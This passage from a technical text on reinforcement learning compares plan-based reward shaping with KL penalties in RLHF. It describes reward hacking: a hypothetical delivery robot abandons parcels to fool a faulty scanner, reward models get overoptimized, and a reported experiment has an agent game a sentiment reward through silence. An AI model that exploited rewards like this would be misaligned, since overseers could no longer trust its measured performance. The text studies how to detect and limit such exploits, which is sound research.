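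The linear version has trouble with long plans because, with γ below 1, the agent loses (1 − γ)Φ(s) for every action that completes no new step. This loss grows with the potential, while the gain from the next step does not. At γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from plan step 1 to step 2 can take 67 further actions before the losses outweigh the gain. After moving from step 10 to step 11, it can take only eight. With the exponential version, it can take 343 after each new step, however far into the plan it is.

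The experiments also included ASGRL, which uses an approximate symbolic model only to identify subgoals. It learns several policies for reaching each subgoal and a higher-level controller that chooses among them. This helps when a subgoal is ambiguous, such as when the model requires "a key" but only one key fits. Each method had 500,000 training steps and ten runs per task.

| Task | Fault in the plan | Q-learning, no plan | ASGRL | Linear bonus | Exponential bonus |
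|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | omits a hidden key and a tube, and sends the agent down a ladder that then breaks | succeeds | succeeds, usually slightly faster | succeeds, usually slightly faster | succeeds, usually slightly faster |
| Household | does not say which key fits which door | reliable in 40% of runs | more reliable | reliable by the end | reliable sooner |
| Household, longer plan | also has ten useless steps | as above | slightly slower than before | never succeeds | highest success rate |
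| Minecraft | collects four pieces of wood first, but the agent can carry only one | never succeeds | never succeeds | one run, unreliably | all ten runs after 150,000 steps |

With the longer household plan, the linear bonus did worse than Q-learning without any plan. The optimal policy under the bonus was still the right one, but the agent had learned to avoid the later plan steps and did not recover within the training time. The invariance result does not cover how long a correction takes, and a flawed plan can make it take much longer.

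Shaping and subgoal methods behave differently on the Minecraft task. According to Müller and colleagues, ASGRL needs at least one successful route that follows the plan's order, and this task had no such route. With the exponential bonus, the agent could skip the repeated wood collection and learn to gather more wood when it needed it. An ASGRL agent also tries to reach as many subgoals as possible, so it does not learn to drop useless ones. This makes its behavior more faithful to the plan, which can help or hurt.

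These results come from agents that store values in a table, and the exponential bonus may not transfer well to neural networks. In a ten-step plan with b = 32, the bonus for the first step is less than a ten-trillionth of the reward for the goal. A table can store such a small difference, but a network's approximation errors would probably hide it. Müller and colleagues found that smaller values of b also worked in the household task, as long as b exceeded 1/γ. However, they measured only how often the agents reached the goal, so the successful agents may still have been taking the useless steps.

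Some designers may prefer a weaker guarantee if it allows faster learning. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* replaces the guarantee of strict optimality with one that covers only the agent's long-term behavior. The bonuses this allows can speed up learning more when the agent has an approximate plan, but the agent might keep taking a slower route to the goal.

The table below compares the three alternatives with a constant KL penalty toward a smoothed reference.

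| Method | What happens at a wrong step | Fidelity after training | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | the agent comes to prefer another action only if it gains more than β ln((1 − ε)/ε) | errors below the threshold remain, and equally good actions keep the reference's odds | β, together with ε |
| Exploration budget | the agent replaces a costly step after finding a better one, but can get stuck at an impossible one | planned steps remain where exploration found nothing better, with no guarantee | ξ, and how often exploration starts |
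| Hard restriction (DARLING) | the agent avoids the step if another allowed plan does | every action belongs to an allowed plan | μ |
| Potential-based bonus | the agent corrects the step in the limit, though the bonus can delay this | no guarantee | none; Φ affects only learning |

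## The KL penalty in RLHF compared with a penalty toward a plan

The best-known use of a KL penalty toward a reference policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns from a reward and is penalized for moving away from an earlier version of itself. The formula is the same as for a penalty toward a plan, but designers add it for a different reason. In RLHF they add it mainly because they distrust the reward, whereas a designer who starts from a plan often distrusts the plan and relies on the reward to correct it.

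### RLHF in three steps

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained language models on human judgments to summarize text and to continue it in a given style. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a later version, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT from its language model GPT-3:

1. Contractors write good responses to prompts, and the researchers train GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised model becomes the reference policy.
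2. Contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learns to give a score r(x, y) to a response y to the prompt x. The difference between two scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first response.
3. PPO trains a copy of the supervised model on 31,000 prompts to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

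Because the average is over the policy's own responses, the second term is β times the reverse KL. The training objective for the main InstructGPT models also included a term that rewarded them for predicting ordinary text, so that they would not lose other skills.

InstructGPT used a KL penalty weight of β = 0.02. Among the weights tested, values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, while 0 and 2 gave poor results. A reward difference of 1 between two responses means that people prefer the better one about 73 percent of the time. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing the better response over the other by e⁵⁰, so the penalty is weak unless the reference policy gives the better response an extremely low probability.

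Other projects used quite different weights. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) set the weight, there called λ_KL, to 0.001. The KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically below 0.1, and the paper says that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) tried five weights from 0.01 to 0.2 for its RLHF baseline.

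### How the two references differ

A language model starts RLHF as a copy of its reference, so the divergence is zero at first and the penalty only limits later changes. An agent with a plan-derived reference often starts from random weights, so the penalty also has to move it toward the plan. The language model and its reference also use the same tokens, while a plan's operators have to be translated into the agent's actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the reference is usually the supervised model but can be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning.

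RLHF needs no smoothing because a language model gives nearly every token some probability, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole response can still be extremely small. The language model learns these probabilities from text, whereas the designer of a plan-derived reference usually has to choose ε. Setting ε to zero would also violate a condition of the convergence proof by Serra-Gomez and colleagues, which requires the ratio π/π_ref to be defined almost everywhere.

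A language model also gives a prediction after any text, so the KL penalty always has something to compare the policy with, though the prediction may be a poor guide in unfamiliar situations. A plan specifies no action for states it does not cover, so a penalty toward a plan has no reference in those states unless the designer adds replanning or a default.

The environments differ too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in RLHF each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Appending a given token to a given state always leads to the same next state, and the reward model scores only the finished response. Without discounting, the token penalties add up to the KL divergence between whole responses, a result that *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) gives for trajectories in general. The closed form for the delivery robot's routes therefore applies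 exactly to complete responses. For a robot among doors that other people open and close, the penalties still add up over the steps, but the closed form does not hold.

### Corrections and exploits at the same weight

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) say in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the KL term keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Their reward model had a bias that a policy could exploit. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6 percent of the time. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of people outside their training group with 69.6 percent accuracy. Human judgments can also be at fault. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that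 their summarization models exploited simple heuristics that the human judges relied on.

A plan-guided agent can have both problems at once, a wrong plan and a wrong reward. Suppose that one of the delivery robot's corridors is slower than the domain model says, and that the alternative really saves 0.4 minutes. Near the lab, a faulty scanner registers parcels from the hallway. By leaving the parcel outside the door, the robot can end the trip 0.8 minutes early on the record, although nobody receives the parcel. Each deviation takes one departure from the plan. With ε = 0.05, the formula from the worked example gives these results:

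| β | Gain needed to prefer the deviation | Trips with the correction (gain 0.4) | Trips with the exploit (gain 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 74% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 28% | 74% |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 17% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 1.18 | 13% | 28% |

At β = 0.2, the robot usually keeps the plan's real mistake and usually abandons the parcel. β has to be below 0.136 to correct the mistake on most trips, but above 0.272 to prevent the exploit on most trips. Changing ε scales both limits by the same factor, so no single β can do both. With a cloning penalty, β similarly has to be below 0.2 for the correction and above 0.4 to prevent the exploit.

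The penalty weight can only distinguish between deviations by their estimated gain. It would work well if the sizes were reversed, with a gain of 0.8 from correcting a plan error and 0.4 from an exploit. But there is some reason to expect exploits to have large estimated gains, because an agent that searches for high reward will tend to find actions whose reward is overstated, and the overstatement counts toward the gain.

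The two penalties can differ in how informative their reference policies are. Suppose two unusual responses by a language model both score 0.8 above the usual one. Under the reference, one is fluent, with odds of 1 to 19 against the usual response, and the other is gibberish, with odds of e⁻²⁰. At β = 0.2, the fluent response needs a gain of 0.59 to become as likely as the usual one and the gibberish needs 4, so only the fluent one becomes common. The reference therefore provides information about which responses are sensible, which a plan with the same ε for every departure does not. Even a language model helps only against exploits to which it assigns low probability, and an overlong summary may not be one of them.

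### Over-optimization of a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust their reward model by training policies with a range of penalty weights and asking people to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. The summaries improved under light optimization. With further optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

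Because such comparisons are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a model play the part of the people. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then trained a policy on the proxy's score and checked it against the gold model's. If d is the square root of KL(π || π_ref), the gold score under reinforcement learning closely follows

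d (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants (α and β in the paper). The score rises, peaks where ln d = a/b − 1, and falls back to its starting value where ln d = a/b. At that point the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large as at the peak.

Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

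Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one at different weights, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty stopped the policy sooner, much as ending training early would have. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more widely, a larger β keeps a policy closer to its reference but does not improve the departures that remain. The delivery robot's table shows the same pattern for a uniform ε. Stopping early can still help, which may be why InstructGPT did poorly at β = 0.

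Several later papers followed up on the experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on human comparisons without a reward model, when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

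Divergence is also a poor way to compare different training methods. Gao and colleagues tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The divergence of this method from the reference is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 60,000 responses gives only about 10 nats (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence for a similar improvement. They add that a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially while keeping KL divergence low.

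### Rare but enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the size of this budget may not matter if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the reference, but their true quality is no better than the reference's. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

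Suppose that under the reference policy the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. A policy that raises the probability of rewards above 100 from one in a million to one in a hundred increases its average reward by at least 1, with a divergence of about 0.08. Raising the probability of rewards above 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ also adds at least 1, but with a divergence of only 0.002. If the probability of large rewards instead falls exponentially, as e⁻ᵗ, the divergence is about 1 in both cases, so targeting larger rewards no longer achieves the same gain with less divergence.

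Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality grows without bound as β approaches zero. To find out whether errors are light-tailed in practice, they examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence they found 1 percent of the time would have added more than 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

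These findings do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think it probably fell because errors and quality are not independent, since responses with large errors may also be worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF.

Heavy tails are easier to avoid when the reward is simple. The delivery robot loses 1 per minute and can never earn more than 0, so an exploit can gain at most the four minutes that the planned trip takes. This bound rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but exploiting the faulty scanner needs only 0.8 minutes.

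### A reference that imitates people

A small divergence from the reference can also be misleading when the reference only approximates the policy that people trust. Suppose a careful person never takes a certain action, but a model of that person gives it a probability of one in a thousand because the data cannot rule it out. A policy that matches the model exactly will take the action one time in a thousand, so its divergence from the person is infinite even though its divergence from the model is zero.

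*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agent could exploit this doubt. Its theory assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable explanation of the data and favors short ones. For any explanation of how people behave, a slightly longer one predicts the same behavior until some new event happens, after which people maximize the reward. Data from before the event fit both explanations equally well. If the second is 20 bits longer, it has at least about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent that waits for the event and then acts as the longer explanation predicts has a total divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps very little, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

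Their experiment used the language model Mixtral both as the reference and as a simulated student. The agent played the teacher and earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They first tried a constant penalty weight but could not find one that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a weight large enough to prevent this also prevented the agent from learning anything. The delivery robot's table shows the same dilemma. They switched to a fixed KL budget for each conversation, which could be up to 256 tokens long.

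With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, so the agent received a steady reward when both stayed silent. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, after which more silence was likely under Mixtral. With 10 nats, the agent also moved toward silence but could not ensure it every time. A language model that compared transcripts rated the unmodified Mixtral better than the 20-nat agent 88.7 percent of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 84.7 percent of the time. The sample is small, with three runs at each budget. Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth run at 10 nats because the agent had learned too little, and they note that the experiment does not test every part of the theory.

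A replanning reference would have kept penalizing the silence. It looks only at the current state, so it recommends the plan's next step again no matter how many times the agent has not taken it. With ε = 0.05, departing from the plan with certainty 20 times in a row adds up to a penalty of about 60 nats. A long correction of the plan also incurs a large penalty for the same reason. A network that imitates a planner using the history of past actions could lose this persistence, and a reference that becomes uniform in states the plan does not cover does lose it.

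### Using information beyond the reward

A designer could vary β by state. With β = 0.1 at the doubtful corridor and 0.4 near the lab, the delivery robot makes the correction on 74 percent of trips and uses the exploit on 28 percent. The designer must know in advance which part of the plan is doubtful, and the method fails if the error and the exploit occur at the same junction.

Filters like the Q-filter for block stacking find the doubtful steps automatically, but they rely on estimates of the same reward that the policy is trained on. An accurate critic would assign a value 0.8 higher to leaving the parcel in the hallway than to the planned delivery, so the filter would remove the penalty and make the exploit easier. Filters suit a designer who trusts the reward and doubts the plan, but they can't resolve cases where both are doubtful.

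Checking the domain model's predictions gives evidence that does not depend on the reward. After each step, the system can compare the observed facts with the effects the planner predicted, and the actual travel time with the predicted one. The slow corridor would fail the second check, so the designer could lower β there. If a separate camera showed the parcel was not in the lab, the system would have evidence of the exploit. A fault that made both the camera and the scanner give false readings would still go unnoticed.

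Cohen and colleagues propose using disagreement among possible references as another source of information. Their pessimistic imitator keeps all the explanations of the trusted person's behavior that still fit the data well, and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the remainder. If the true explanation is among those kept, a KL budget relative to this imitator limits the agent at least as strictly as the same budget relative to the trusted person would.

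The idea extends naturally to plans, though Cohen and colleagues do not discuss them. A designer could run the planner on several candidate domain models. Suppose there are two, and one recommends corridor A with probability 0.95 while the other recommends corridor B with probability 0.95. The lowest probability for each corridor is 0.05, so the robot takes each one 5 percent of the time and asks for help the other 90 percent. Where the models agree, it never asks. This would catch a disputed precondition or travel time, but not an error that all the models share, such as a missing predicate. The method is intractable for general imitators, and Cohen and colleagues did not test it experimentally. They do cite a proof that requests for help become rare over time.

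In RLHF, the usual second source is more human judgment. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model on fresh labels k times at equal distances along the way raises the final gold score by b d ln k. The equivalent for the robot would be to check occasionally whether the parcels had arrived and correct the reward accordingly.

### Keeping, resetting or dropping the term

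Since 2025, researchers have reconsidered the KL term for reasoning models, which learn to solve problems in fields such as mathematics and programming. A program can often check the answers, so the reward is more reliable than a learned score, while the reference is a weaker model that training should surpass. In this respect, reasoning models are closer to the case of a doubtful plan than to ordinary RLHF.

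One argument for dropping the KL penalty, reported in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), is that a model without it can explore more and needs less memory, as there is no reference model to store. According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), others argue that models naturally move away from their starting point when they learn long chains of reasoning. Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance also supports dropping it, although that finding comes from a learned reward.

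*Scaling Up RL* keeps the KL penalty. It found that the penalty maintained the variety of the model's outputs better than other methods, and it credits the penalty with stabilizing training and reducing overfitting to misleading rewards. It says that arguments for removing the penalty often concern models that have had no supervised training, whose starting behavior is less worth preserving. *A Comedy of Estimators* adds that the penalty can protect a model's general language abilities, which training on a narrow reward may erase. There is still reason for caution when a program checks the answers, because it can accept a correct answer that the model guessed.

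Many projects compromise by resetting the reference during training. In *Scaling Up RL*, the KL term gradually came to dominate the loss, and updates became smaller. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer's state. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also updates its reference periodically.

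*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference policy with lowering the penalty's weight. One version kept the original reference and used a weight of β/i in round i, which has the same optimum as resetting if every round runs to completion. This falling weight did better than a constant one, and resets did better than both. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the good region it reached in the previous round, whereas with a falling weight the penalty still measures distance only from the original reference. Gandhi and colleagues had also found resets more stable in their Countdown experiment.

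After a reset, however, the penalty keeps the agent close to its recent behavior, including any exploit it has learned, instead of to the plan. Resets make more sense when the plan was only meant to get the agent started.

A penalty may also not have the effect expected from its β if the program computes its gradient incorrectly. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects and papers estimate the KL divergence from samples and then differentiate the estimate, which generally gives the wrong gradient. The simplest estimate is log π(y) − log π_ref(y) for a response y sampled from the policy. Its average is the reverse KL, but differentiating it removes the reference term and leaves ∇ log π(y), which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Such a penalty adds noise without pulling the policy toward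 the reference, whatever the value of β.

Another common estimate, which the original version of GRPO puts in its loss, is

π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 − log( π_ref(y)/π(y) )

This estimator also averages to the reverse KL, but differentiating it on samples from the current policy gives, on average, the gradient of the forward KL, which is the cloning direction. At a single junction with β = 0.1, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the delivery robot would take the wrong corridor on about 9 percent of trips, instead of the 0.09 percent expected under the reverse KL. A designer can detect the first mistake by training with the reward set to zero, since a working penalty should bring the policy back to the plan. The second mistake passes this test because both directions lead to the same policy when there is no reward. Detecting it requires a small problem with a known plan error, where the two penalties should give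 different rates of correction.
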